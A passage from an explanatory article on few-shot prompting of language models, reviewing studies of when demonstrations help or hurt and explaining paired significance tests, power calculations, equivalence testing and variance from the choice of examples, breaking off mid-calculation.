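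Models with a larger content shift tended to gain more from demonstrations on the news task. The rank correlation was 0.65 (p = 0.043), but it rests on only ten models and falls to 0.50 without Granite. Ovcharov also blocked Llama 3.3 70B's attention to the demonstrations, which raised its accuracy from 55.9% to 59.3%, slightly above the 58.3% it scored zero-shot. The paper takes this as proof that the demonstrations did harm, but the evidence is weak. On 204 test items, the gain is seven correct answers over few-shot prompting and two over zero-shot.

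Classification differs from open-ended generation, and a shift in the hidden state doesn't show whether the answers improved. The same control could still be used for summaries or translations. A researcher would replace the demonstrations with unrelated text of the same length and score the outputs. Any gain that remained could not come from the content of the examples. Ovcharov points out that random text, unlike real demonstrations, has no syntax and an odd mix of words. Fluent sentences on other subjects would probably be a better choice.

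### Correct examples that do harm

In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied sentiment classification using prompts that each contained 32 labelled sentences. In one condition, they edited the sentences to reverse their meaning and changed the labels to match, so every demonstration was still correct. For example, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" (positive) became "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" (negative). In a control condition, they replaced the sentences with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east."

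The table shows the percentage of test sentences that some of the models classified correctly, averaged over 100 runs.

| Model | No examples | Ordinary examples | Edited examples | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 96.4 | 100.0 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
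| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

For the smaller models, correct examples were worse than irrelevant ones or none at all. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a prompt full of reversed sentences leads the model to treat reversal as part of the task and apply it to ordinary test sentences with similar wording. When they made the edited sentences look less like the originals, the damage was milder at low proportions of edited examples. The largest models showed almost no damage.

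The study also covers logic puzzles and maths problems, where the edits added distracting facts without changing the answers. With eight demonstrations on the hard logic puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, just below its zero-shot score of 53.0%.

None of these tasks is open-ended generation either. In generation, a similar case might be a prompt with five good headlines that all come from sports reports. Each one is correct, but together they could lead the model to write a headline about a court ruling in the language of sport. The effect may even be stronger in generation, because the model has to produce whole phrases and not just a label, but Qiu and colleagues didn't test this. Each example should be correct, but the set as a whole should also resemble the texts that the model will have to handle.

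### Stronger models and worked solutions

The immunity of the largest models fits a common view that strong models no longer need examples. Much of the evidence for this view comes from mathematics. Cheng and colleagues traced part of the apparent few-shot gain on school maths problems to a faulty scoring script. They also tested what the examples did when that script was in use.

Accuracy fell as more of each worked example was replaced with "xxx", first the question, then the solution as well, and finally the closing phrase "So the answer is …". The closing phrase alone still helped, but with everything masked, accuracy returned to roughly the zero-shot level. The examples had mainly taught the models to finish in a form that the script could read.

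Using higher-quality worked solutions as examples, written by the stronger models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, brought little or no improvement over zero-shot prompting. Replacing half of the words in the solutions with "XXX" usually did little harm. Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore the examples.

One of their own results suggests otherwise. On 1,319 school maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B got 183 wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 of the errors were the same. The examples therefore corrected 92 answers and introduced 91 new errors, changing the outcome on about one problem in seven. The model used greedy decoding, so random sampling can't explain the difference. The model didn't ignore the examples, though it may have reacted to the presence of extra text and not to the reasoning in it.

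Examples can have a much stronger effect on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five such models worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1 to problems similar to the test question. On AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, one solution lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 percentage points and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, one solution lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 points and three lowered it by 4 to 8.

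Wang and colleagues found two kinds of failure in the outputs. Sometimes the model copied steps from the example because it looked like the new problem. In one case, both problems involved the digits 1 to 8, and the model copied a step about sums of 18 that didn't fit the new problem. In other cases, the model failed to use a helpful method from the example. One example listed every forbidden pair, and the new problem called for a similar list of forbidden triples, but the model reduced the rule to pairs.

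The proposed remedy, Insight-to-Solve, uses a worked example in stages. The model compares the example problem with the new one, notes which methods might transfer, and then solves the new problem from those notes without seeing the worked solution. An extended version adds rounds in which the model criticises and revises its reasoning. On AIME, accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 42.0% with no examples to 48.0% with the basic method and 51.3% with the extended one. For GPT-4.1, the basic method raised accuracy from 34% to 48%.

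It is uncertain how much of this gain came from the examples, because the method also uses more computation. Wang and colleagues compared it with majority voting, where the model solves each problem several times without examples and its most frequent answer is used. Three votes raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score to 46.7%, close to the basic method's 48.0%. With 32 votes it reached 52.0%, slightly better than the extended method. AIME 2025 also has only 30 problems, so each one is worth more than three percentage points.

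The study also used GPT-4.1 to judge answers to open-ended questions. On these, the extended method changed scores by −2.0 to +10.7 points compared with no examples, and five of the six changes were below 4 points. These questions are closer to text generation than competition maths is, but they still test reasoning more than writing.

### Do strong models still need examples?

If examples taught only format, or knowledge that a strong model already has, a strong model with a clear instruction wouldn't need them. This is roughly the case in school maths, where the models can already solve the problems and one sentence is enough to explain where to put the answer. The models that Cheng and colleagues call strong, such as Qwen2.5, date from 2024, so newer ones should need examples for such problems even less.

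The same may not hold where a model lacks the knowledge. Zhang, Aycock and Miyao (2026), in *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning*, ran the shuffled-pairs test in both situations. They gave models sentences in an unnamed language with English translations and asked a question about its grammar, such as whether numerals come before nouns. Shuffling the translations so that they no longer matched the sentences changed the accuracy of Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B by at most 0.6 points with up to 128 pairs. The models often recognised the language and answered from memory.

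The researchers then disguised the languages with a cipher that replaced letters and accents. The models could then rarely identify the language, and the same shuffling lowered scores by 2.8 to 6.1 points. The finding that the mapping hardly matters may therefore apply only to things the model has already learned. This task also isn't generation, and even then the models didn't use the pairs very well. They often defaulted to English grammar for the unknown language.

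Results were similar for translation from Manchu, a critically endangered language of north-east China. In *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o translate 337 sentences into English with dictionary entries in the prompt. Adding ten random sentence pairs raised BLEU only from 7.55 to 7.66, while ten pairs that resembled the test sentence raised it to 8.84. Both kinds of pair show the format equally well, so the extra gain probably came from relevant words and phrases. However, a score for similarity of meaning barely changed (61.1 to 61.4 out of 100), and the dictionary had helped far more than any of the examples.

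When Pei and colleagues disguised the Manchu words with a cipher, most models did only slightly worse, because they had been relying mainly on the material in the prompt. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) reports similar evidence for Kalamang, a language absent from the models' training data. Removing the translated sentences from the prompt lowered quality by up to 8 points, while adding grammar explanations to those sentences raised chrF++ by at most 0.7 points.

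A few examples fall far short of teaching a model to write a new language. In *RASHID* (2026), Bafna, Shim and colleagues disguised ten well-known languages, including French, Hindi and Turkish, and had GPT-5.1 translate them. Adding three similar examples to a word list helped with particular words and kept the translations on topic. Even with further information about grammar, an LLM judge gave only 11.9% of the translations into English, and 1% of those into the disguised languages, more than the lowest mark. The scoring is strict, since a single critical error is enough for the lowest mark, but the researchers also read the outputs themselves and found them unusable.

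House style is another kind of knowledge that even a capable model may lack. A model can't learn that one newspaper avoids puns in its headlines unless it is given that newspaper's headlines or rules. An instruction can state such a rule if somebody has noticed it, but other habits are hard to put into words, such as how lightly to edit a Wikipedia sentence. Rare formats, such as the layout of one company's incident reports, are probably similar.

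Testing style separately requires holding the content fixed. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) does this by giving the model a summary of the text it should write, along with samples of the author's other writing. The summary supplies the content, so the samples are needed only for style. The study concludes that models still struggle to imitate ordinary people's style from samples. Examples may therefore be necessary for house style but not enough to produce it.

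More samples don't always help. In *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026), which also tested imitation of individual authors, performance peaked at five excerpts, although the tests went up to 20. But Lu and colleagues found that translation into low-resource languages kept improving up to 1,000 demonstrations. A model can pick up a format from one or two examples and perhaps the main features of a style from five, but a language has thousands of words, and each new sentence pair may contain some that the model hasn't seen.

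## Testing a difference on the same test items

An average gain is only worth reporting if chance alone would rarely produce one as large. Few papers check this. Arawjo (2026) reports in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that only 16% of benchmark papers include any statistics. A study of Bengali headlines does check, and it gives its figures in enough detail to work through.

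Kabir, Ahmed and Osama (2026), in *When Less Is Enough*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B write headlines for 505 articles of religious news. Each prompt contained an instruction in Bengali and the article's first three paragraphs, and the model wrote one headline per article at temperature 0.7. The few-shot prompts used the same randomly drawn examples for every article. The BERTScores below use the newspaper's headlines as references.

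| Model | Demonstrations | Zero-shot score | Few-shot score | Average gain | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 0.720 | 0.760 | 0.04 | 0.032 to 0.047 | below 0.001 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 0.755 | 0.761 | 0.0056 | −0.0024 to 0.0138 | 0.252 |

Gemini clearly gained on this metric, and nearly all of the gain came from the first demonstration. The Llama result could mean that a demonstration has no effect on Llama, or that 505 articles are too few to detect the effect.

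### The paired standard error

For each of the study's 505 articles, the paired difference is d = A − B, where A is the few-shot score and B is the zero-shot score. The null hypothesis is that d averages zero over all articles of this kind, not just the 505 tested. As Kotawala (2026) points out in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, the average over the tested items is a known number, so no test is needed to find out whether it is zero.

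The standard error says how much the average difference would vary from one sample of articles to another. If the articles are independent, the variance of a sum is the sum of the variances, so the sum of n differences has variance n × Var(d). Dividing the sum by n gives the average and divides the variance by n². That leaves Var(d)/n, and the square root is the standard error:

SE = SD(d) / √n

With a few hundred items, the average difference roughly follows a bell curve, so the 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this calculation whenever two models answer the same questions, and it works equally well for two prompts.

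The formula fails if the items come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage or several sentences from one document. The analyst then has to account for correlation between the differences within each group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that this correction roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

Why work with d at all, when a paper could just compare the two averages? The reason lies in how the variance of a difference breaks down:

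Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when the two prompts tend to do well and badly on the same items. This should usually happen, because some articles have a more obvious headline than others. Pairing removes that shared variation. If the scores are unrelated, the last term is zero and pairing doesn't help.

In another comparison from the Bengali study, Gemini scored 0.719 when given the whole article and 0.727 when given only the first paragraph. The interval for the paired difference runs from 0.003 to 0.012, which excludes zero. A reader who looked only at the intervals around the two averages could miss this difference, because they overlap (0.715 to 0.724 and 0.722 to 0.732). The standard error of the paired difference is about 0.0023, compared with 0.0037 if the scores had been unrelated. Without pairing, the study would have needed more than two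 and a half times as many articles to reach the same precision.

The Llama result looks different. Its interval is 0.0162 wide, and a 95% interval spans 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors, so:

SE = 0.0162 / 3.92 ≈ 0.0041

SD(d) = 0.0041 × √505 ≈ 0.093

Kabir and colleagues also report the standard deviation of each set of scores, 0.064 without a demonstration and 0.068 with one. If the paired scores were uncorrelated, SD(d) would be √(0.064² + 0.068²), also 0.093. The correlation must therefore have been close to zero, so pairing the scores barely reduced the standard error of the difference.

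A correlation of about zero is odd. Random sampling at temperature 0.7 does weaken the correlation, because two headlines drawn separately share the difficulty of the article but not the random variation from sampling. In Miller's formulas, too, the covariance comes entirely from the average score that each item would get over many outputs. But Gemini's comparison of paragraph and article still had a correlation of about 0.6 at the same temperature. The two other intervals printed for Llama also imply a correlation of about zero. One of them is for the comparison of the first three paragraphs with the whole article, and for 126 of those articles the two inputs were practically the same text.

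Llama's scores may really be that erratic, or its intervals may have come from scores that weren't matched article by article. It isn't possible to tell which from the printed figures, but it matters for the conclusion. With a correlation of 0.6, the standard error would be 0.0026 and the interval for the same gain would run from about 0.0004 to 0.0108, just above zero.

### Bootstrap, sign flips and ranks

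The bell-curve formula is the simplest way to test a paired difference, but three other methods rely less on it. Suppose that adding an example changes the scores of six articles by +0.02, +0.03, +0.04, +0.05, +0.06 and −0.12. The average gain is 0.013. A real study would need far more articles, but six keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

The paired bootstrap imitates drawing new test sets:

1. Draw six articles at random from the six, putting each one back after drawing it. Some articles will come up twice and others not at all.
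2. Average the differences of the articles drawn. A draw of +0.03, +0.03, −0.12, +0.05, +0.02 and +0.06 gives 0.012.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and sort the averages.
4. Take the range that holds the middle 95% of them as the confidence interval. If it excludes zero, the difference is significant at the 0.05 level.

The bootstrap is paired because it always keeps an article's two scores together. Kabir and colleagues used 10,000 draws and a refinement called BCa, which shifts the cut-off points when the distribution of the averages is lopsided.

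A sign-flip permutation test instead assumes the null hypothesis that the example made no difference. Under that assumption, an article's two headlines could equally well have come from the opposite prompts, so each difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. Six differences allow 2⁶ = 64 patterns of signs. In 46 of them, the average is at least as far from zero as the observed 0.013, so the p-value is 46/64 = 0.72. With 505 articles there are too many patterns to list, so the analyst tries several thousand random ones.

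The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also flips signs, but it first replaces the size of each difference with its rank. The smallest change, 0.02, gets rank 1 and the largest, 0.12, gets rank 6. The ranks of the gains add up to 15, and the one loss has rank 6. Of the 64 patterns, 28 are at least as uneven, so the p-value is 0.44. This is lower than in the permutation test because the loss, which is twice the size of the largest gain, is only one rank above it.

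The Wilcoxon test uses ranks, which limits the influence of a few extreme outputs. But it tests whether gains outweigh losses in rank, so it can be significant while the average gain remains uncertain. This seems to have happened in the Bengali study. With three demonstrations and an English instruction, adding details such as the article's category and sentiment raised Gemini's BERTScore by 0.0025. Kabir and colleagues call this significant based on a Wilcoxon p-value of 0.0148. They print an interval of 0.0023 to 0.0074, which would put the estimate almost at its lower edge. The first figure is probably missing a minus sign, since −0.0023 would put the estimate in the middle. If so, the interval includes zero even though the Wilcoxon test is significant.

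The right method depends partly on sample size. Arawjo simulated evaluations with 15 to 100 items and found that most bootstrap intervals were too narrow, so they missed the true value more often than they should. For p-values on numeric scores, the simulations favoured the Wilcoxon test. The Bengali study used 505 articles, well above the simulated range.

Even a correctly run paired test can mislead if the scores come from a biased LLM judge. If the judge gives longer summaries higher scores and the demonstrations make summaries longer, the test will correctly find that the judge's scores went up, even if human readers see no improvement. Arawjo's simulations show that high agreement between the judge and human raters does not prevent this problem. On rating scales, the risk of a false positive was highest at agreement of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually describe as almost perfect.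 The proposed remedy is to have people rate a random sample of at least 15 outputs and use those ratings to estimate and subtract the judge's bias.

### Why BLEU needs resampling

All of this assumes that every test item has its own score. BERTScore meets that condition, but standard BLEU, with its pooled counts, doesn't.

Suppose one output has two words, one of which matches the reference, and another has ten words, nine of which match. The average of the two precisions is 0.70, but the pooled precision is 10/12, or 0.83. BLEU also pools counts across sentences, so the difference between two BLEU scores is not an average of sentence differences, and SD(d)/√n cannot be used to calculate its standard error.

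Resampling avoids the problem. In a bootstrap, the analyst draws sentences with replacement, calculates BLEU separately for the few-shot and zero-shot outputs from their pooled counts on those sentences, and subtracts one score from the other. Repeating this gives a confidence interval. In a permutation test, the analyst repeatedly swaps the two prompts' outputs on about half of the sentences, chosen at random, and recalculates both BLEU scores. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for plain averages but makes an exception for complicated estimators, which include BLEU.

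Some researchers calculate BLEU for each sentence and run a Wilcoxon test on those scores. This is a valid test of sentence-level BLEU, but it doesn't test the pooled score that their paper reports.

### How small a gain a study can detect

A p-value of 0.252 doesn't show that the demonstration had no effect on Llama. The interval contains zero, but it also contains a gain of 0.0138, about a third of what Gemini gained.

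The standard error shows what the study was able to find. To be significant, an observed gain must exceed 1.96 standard errors. Observed gains scatter around the true one, and 80% of them lie above the true gain minus 0.84 standard errors. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true gain must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

smallest detectable gain = 2.80 × 0.0041 ≈ 0.012

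So the study had a good chance of detecting a gain of 0.012, but it could easily have missed one half that size. Turning the formula round gives the number of test items needed to detect a gain of size δ:

n = (2.80 × SD(d) / δ)²

For a gain of 0.0056, this comes to roughly 2,150 articles, more than four times as many as the study had. The table shows how this number changes with the size of the gain and the correlation between the paired scores.

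| True gain in BERTScore | Articles needed, correlation near 0 | Articles needed, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0056 | 2,150 | 880 |
| 0.01 | 680 | 270 |
| 0.02 | 170 | 70 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many articles, so it helps to decide before a study what gain would be useful and plan the number of articles around it. The observed gain of 0.0056 is a poor target because the true gain may be twice as large or zero.

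Miller gives the same formula with extra terms for the randomness of the outputs, which shrink if the model answers each item several times. One of the paper's worked examples miscalculates the variance of the difference between two models whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12 each and a correlation of 0.5. By the formula above, it is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, but the paper gives 1/9. This error raises the number of questions needed to detect a difference of 3 percentage points from about 730 to 969. The advice to use around 1,000 questions is still sensible, since real scores seldom fit these assumptions.

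### Published rankings and summaries

Many published comparisons use too few questions to reliably detect the differences they report. Kotawala took two public leaderboards, which rank models by the share of questions they answer correctly, and calculated how many questions each comparison would need for 80% power at the observed gap. The test set was too small for 11 of 40 comparisons on one leaderboard. On the other, which had 12,032 questions, it was too small for 4 of the 9 comparisons between neighbouring models in the top ten. That number rose to 6 when Kotawala allowed for questions on the same subject being related.

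The size of the gap made most of the difference. On the first leaderboard, none of the seven gaps of up to 2 percentage points met the standard, while all 23 gaps above 5 points did. These are right-or-wrong answers and not generated text, so the exact boundary won't carry over to BLEU or BERTScore. Pairing helped a good deal in these data. A typical comparison needed less than half as many questions as an unpaired formula would ask for. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's assumes pairing.)

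Kotawala's standard requires a gap of at least 2.80 standard errors, rather than the 1.96 needed for statistical significance. On the HellaSwag test, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B were 0.46 points apart over 10,042 questions. One common test gave a p-value of 0.049, and a more exact version gave 0.054. The gap may be real, but the test set is only about half as large as the standard requires for a gap of that size. Falling short of the standard doesn't mean that two models are equal.

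Other papers use the word "significant" without any test. In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models on Text Summarization Tasks*, Aly, Soliman and AbdelAziz (2025) gave six open models 1, 3, 5 or 7 demonstrations for summarising news, chat conversations and scientific papers. They report a "significant improvement across all models" but give no p-values, standard errors or intervals.

Some gains are so large that a significance test would probably confirm them. On 819 chat conversations, Mixtral's ROUGE-1 score, which is based on single words shared with a reference text, rose from 38.8 with its best zero-shot prompt to 45.9 with seven demonstrations. Even if the difference between the two scores varied across conversations with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the average gain would be 0.7 points, about a tenth of the gain.

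The paper's claim of an improvement "across all models" is a bigger problem, because its own tables contradict it. On the CNN/Daily Mail news articles, Gemma 7B's ROUGE-1 fell from 36.7 with its best zero-shot prompt to 21.8 with one demonstration. Mistral 7B scored lower with every number of demonstrations than with its best zero-shot prompt. A significance test would not have fixed this, or two other problems. The few-shot template was worded differently from the zero-shot ones, so part of any change may come from the wording. For one zero-shot prompt, the ROUGE scores on a second news dataset are identical to those on CNN/Daily Mail for all six models, which looks like a copying error.

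### Showing that a gain is too small to matter

Kabir and colleagues also compared the headlines Llama generated from an article's first three paragraphs with those it generated from the full article. The difference was 0.0008 (p = 0.82), and they concluded there was "no measurable performance difference". The conclusion may be right, but a large p-value can't establish it.

For an equivalence test, the researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least that large, rather than zero as in an ordinary significance test, and the researcher needs enough evidence to reject it. The usual procedure, called TOST for "two one-sided tests", checks separately that the true difference lies below the upper margin and above the lower one, each at the 0.05 level. This amounts to checking whether the whole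 90% confidence interval lies inside the margins.

For Llama with one demonstration, the 90% interval is 0.0056 ± 1.645 × 0.0041, or about −0.001 to 0.012. With a margin of 0.01, the result is inconclusive because a gain above 0.01 is possible. With a margin of 0.02, the two prompts are equivalent, and a paper could state that one demonstration gave Llama no useful gain in BERTScore. For the comparison of three paragraphs with the full article, the interval is about −0.006 to 0.007, which would support equivalence even with a margin of 0.01.

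The verdict therefore depends on the margin, and a researcher who chooses it after seeing the interval can get whichever answer they want. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared versions of a language model by their prediction error and found 5 of 10 pairs equivalent with a margin of 0.02, but all 10 with a margin of 0.03.

A margin needs a justification from outside the data being tested. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale for human ratings of translations, because 3 points is about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores and less than the usual disagreement between raters. For BERTScore, the closest precedent in the literature on summaries is *Information Satisfaction*, which counts two outputs as tied if their scores differ by less than 0.02. That rule compares two individual texts, though.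 An average gain of 0.02 could come from a few articles that improved a lot, so a margin for averages should probably be narrower.

A sufficiently large study can reject equivalence as well as confirm it. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested whether cheaper set-ups matched stronger models at turning written rules into workflows. It used 635 rules for each comparison and a margin of 5 points fixed in advance. One set-up built on GPT-5.3-chat passed as equivalent to GPT-5.2. The best one built on GPT-4.1 failed, and would have needed a margin of 12 points to pass.

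A difference can also be significant and too small to matter at the same time. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four models did better in one language than in the other, by at most 4.8 percentage points. A significance test showed that the gaps weren't zero, and an equivalence test showed that they were smaller than the study's margin of 10 points, so the two versions counted as equivalent.

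### Differences that people agree with

With enough test items, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. The Bengali study's second dataset has 15,012 test articles. If Llama's scores varied as much there, a paired test could reliably detect a gain of about 0.002, which readers would be very unlikely to notice.

In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) studied how large a metric difference between two translation systems has to be before people agree on which system is better. They used human ratings of 6,530 pairs of systems in 94 languages. For each size of metric difference, they took the 300 pairs closest to it and counted how often the system with the better metric score also had the better human rating. Chance alone would give 50% agreement. The table gives the difference needed for three levels of agreement, based on a smooth curve through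 the results. COMET-22 is a trained metric that compares the translation with both the source and a reference translation.

| Metric | 70% agreement | 80% agreement | 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 1.39 | 2.34 | never reached |
| chrF | 1.00 | 1.63 | 3.05 |
| COMET-22 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.94 |

By this table, many reported few-shot gains in translation are modest. Zhang and colleagues found that four demonstrations raised GPT-3.5's score by 1.1 chrF++ when it translated out of English. If chrF++ behaves like chrF, human raters would prefer a system with that lead slightly over 70% of the time. These percentages refer to whole systems, so they don't mean that 70% of readers would notice the difference in a given sentence.

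The thresholds also depend on how closely related the two systems are. When one system was an improved version of the other, a lead of 2 BLEU agreed with human ratings about 90% of the time. For unrelated systems, it agreed about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Comparing two prompts for the same model seems closer to the first case, but if the demonstrations change the style of the output, it becomes more like comparing unrelated systems. Kocmi and colleagues also caution that almost none of their systems were large language models.

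They show that statistical significance is separate from the size of a difference. When they enlarged the test sets for three pairs of systems, the average difference in score stayed about the same while the p-value kept falling. They still recommend significance tests, especially for small differences, because a difference that might be noise isn't worth interpreting.

In a smaller study, *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026), people compared individual translations from a model before and after further training. For Chinese, where training raised the score by 3.94 chrF++, they preferred the new translation in 68% of cases and the old one in 8%. For Bengali, where the gain was 1.98, they preferred the new translation in 20% of cases and the old one in 31%, with the rest tied. For Turkish, where the gain was 0.91, the votes split evenly. The paper describes this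 as a clear threshold but notes that the tests of the smaller gains lacked statistical power.

For summaries, small differences in ROUGE are even less informative. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) estimated the correlation between ROUGE and human judgement using only pairs of systems whose scores were as close as they usually are in practice. Its best estimate was near zero. A paired test on a large test set could therefore show that a small gain in ROUGE is real, but that gain would be almost no evidence of which summaries people would prefer.

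No comparable thresholds seem to exist for BERTScore on Bengali headlines, and Kabir and colleagues had no large-scale human ratings. Gemini's gain of 0.04 is about ten standard errors from zero, so new articles of the same kind would almost certainly show a gain too, at least with the same examples in the prompt. Finding out whether people prefer the new headlines would require asking readers, for instance by having them choose between the two versions without knowing which prompt produced each.

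## Variation from the choice of examples, repeated runs and models

Kabir and colleagues used the same examples for every article, so their test supports a claim about those examples only. Other examples might do better or worse. Testing more articles can't show whether they would, because a lucky set of examples raises the average on any sample of articles.

To support a general claim about few-shot prompting, a researcher needs to test several sets of demonstrations, drawn at random or chosen by a rule stated in advance. Miller treats test questions as a sample from a population of possible questions, and the same reasoning applies to demonstrations. Testing only one set doesn't show how much the gain varies between sets. If the gain's standard deviation across sets were 0.02, Gemini's gain of 0.04 would be only borderline significant.

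### How much the examples matter

Early studies, mostly of classification, found that the order of the examples could greatly affect results. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) summarises two of them. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues found that reordering the same examples could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points. In 2022, Yao Lu and colleagues found that good orders gave results close to the best published, while bad ones did little better than guessing.

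Translation scores varied just as much. In *In-context Examples Selection for Machine Translation*, Agrawal, Zhou and colleagues (2022) tried 100 one-example prompts with the base model XGLM, and the scores differed by up to 20 BLEU points. Noisy or unrelated examples could make the output much worse.

Newer models seem to vary less with the choice and order of examples. Li and colleagues drew ten sets of examples, put each in ten orders and tested 14 open models and GPT-5 Nano with all of them on the same 500 questions. Accuracy had an average standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points between sets and 2.0 between orders of one set. The paper's "generation" tasks are maths problems and exam questions from many subjects, scored on the final answer. On the two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, the standard deviation was 2.2 points between sets and 1.4 to 1.7 between orders.

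Part of that spread comes from having only 500 questions, because two equally good prompts get different questions right. When Cheng and colleagues added examples to a maths prompt, about one answer in seven changed between right and wrong, with almost no effect on the total. If two sets differ that often at random, their averages over 500 questions will have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. Without this random variation, the spread between sets would be about 1.8 points instead of 2.2.

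Results tend to be more stable with larger sets of examples, since one odd example matters less. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), which used language models to rate translations rather than write them, tested five random draws each of one, two, four and eight examples. Results were noticeably less stable with one example than with two or more, but the average hardly changed. For translation involving Javanese, *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) found little difference between taking the first examples in a file and drawing them at random.

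Three examples may still be too few to give stable results. *OptiSeq* (2025) found that reordering three examples changed accuracy by about 12 points when models generated sequences of API calls, the commands one program sends to another. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026), a study of extracting data from documents, also found measurable differences in results between sets of three examples.

### Choosing examples by a rule

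Many systems look up new demonstrations for each test item, and how they choose them can change the size of the gain. Lu and colleagues compared random examples with examples found by BM25, a search formula that ranks sentences higher when they share rare words with the test sentence. Averaged over their ten low-resource languages, a version of BLEU rose from 6.6 without demonstrations to 8.5 with five random ones and 10.9 with five from BM25.

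BM25 does not always choose the best examples. With one example per prompt, Agrawal and colleagues got an average of 22.8 BLEU using BM25 and 27.8 using a fixed example that had worked well on separate data. With 16 examples, BM25 scored 29.7 and random selection scored 28.0.

Choosing examples by a fixed rule removes the variation from random sampling, but the results still depend on the pool the examples come from. In *Prompting PaLM for Translation* (2022), random examples from a smaller, higher-quality pool did better than random examples from the full training data for German and Chinese. A paper should therefore state both the rule and the pool.

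### Three sources of variation

Suppose a study tests n items with m sets of demonstrations and generates r outputs for each combination. Each gain is a sum of four parts:

gain = μ + item effect + set effect + sampling noise

Here μ is the average gain over all possible items and sets. The item effect is how much more demonstrations help on this item than on the average item, and the set effect is how much better this set is than the average set. The sampling noise comes from the randomness of the output.

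Averaging over n items divides the variance of the item effect by n. The set effect takes only m different values, however many items there are, so its variance is divided by m. The noise is new in every output, so its variance is divided by n × m × r. If the parts are independent, the variances add up:

Var(average gain) = σ²(item) / n + σ²(set) / m + σ²(sampling) / (n × m × r)

This assumes that every comparison uses a new zero-shot output. A fuller version adds a term, divided by n × m, to account for example sets that suit some items better than others.

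Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the item and sampling terms for many pairs of models, but not the set term. At temperatures of 0.7 to 1, sampling noise was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. When it is, averaging the scores of several answers per question makes a test much more sensitive. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical paired comparison needs a gap of 8 percentage points to be significant with single answers, but only 2 to 4 points with averaging.

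Kabir and colleagues generated one headline per article at temperature 0.7, so more headlines per article might have narrowed the interval for Llama. However, Wang's data consist of right-or-wrong answers, and the balance between sampling noise and question noise may be different for BERTScore. The balance also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, sampling noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and question noise at 0.2.

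Wang also shows that researchers can estimate sampling noise more precisely from the same data by calculating the variance for each question across repeated runs and then averaging those variances. The more obvious method is to take the standard deviation of the average scores from, say, five runs. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions, the estimate from average scores has about 500 times the variance of the per-question estimate.

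This shortcut works because the noise is independent from one question to the next. But a shared set of demonstrations affects all the questions at once, so five sets provide only five observations of that effect, no matter how many questions there are.

### An invented example

In a made-up example, a researcher tests five random sets of demonstrations on 1,000 articles, generating one headline per article with each set and scoring it from 0 to 100. For any one set, the gains vary across articles with a standard deviation of 10 points, so the standard error of the mean gain is 10 / √1,000 = 0.32 points.

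| Set | Average gain | 95% interval over articles |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.6 | 2.0 to 3.2 |
| B | 1.9 | 1.3 to 2.5 |
| C | 1.1 | 0.5 to 1.7 |
| D | −0.2 | −0.8 to 0.4 |
| E | −0.4 | −1.0 to 0.2 |

A researcher would report a large, highly significant gain after trying only set A, but no gain after trying only set E. Each test would be correct for the set it used.

The average gain over the five sets is 1.0. Suppose the researcher averages each article's five gains and these averages have a standard deviation of 8 points. The standard error over articles is then 8 / √1,000 = 0.25, and the interval runs from 0.5 to 1.5. The gain looks highly significant, but this calculation ignores how much the gain would vary with other sets of examples.

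The five average gains have a standard deviation of 1.30, so the standard error from the choice of sets is 1.30 / √5 = 0.58. Combining the two gives:

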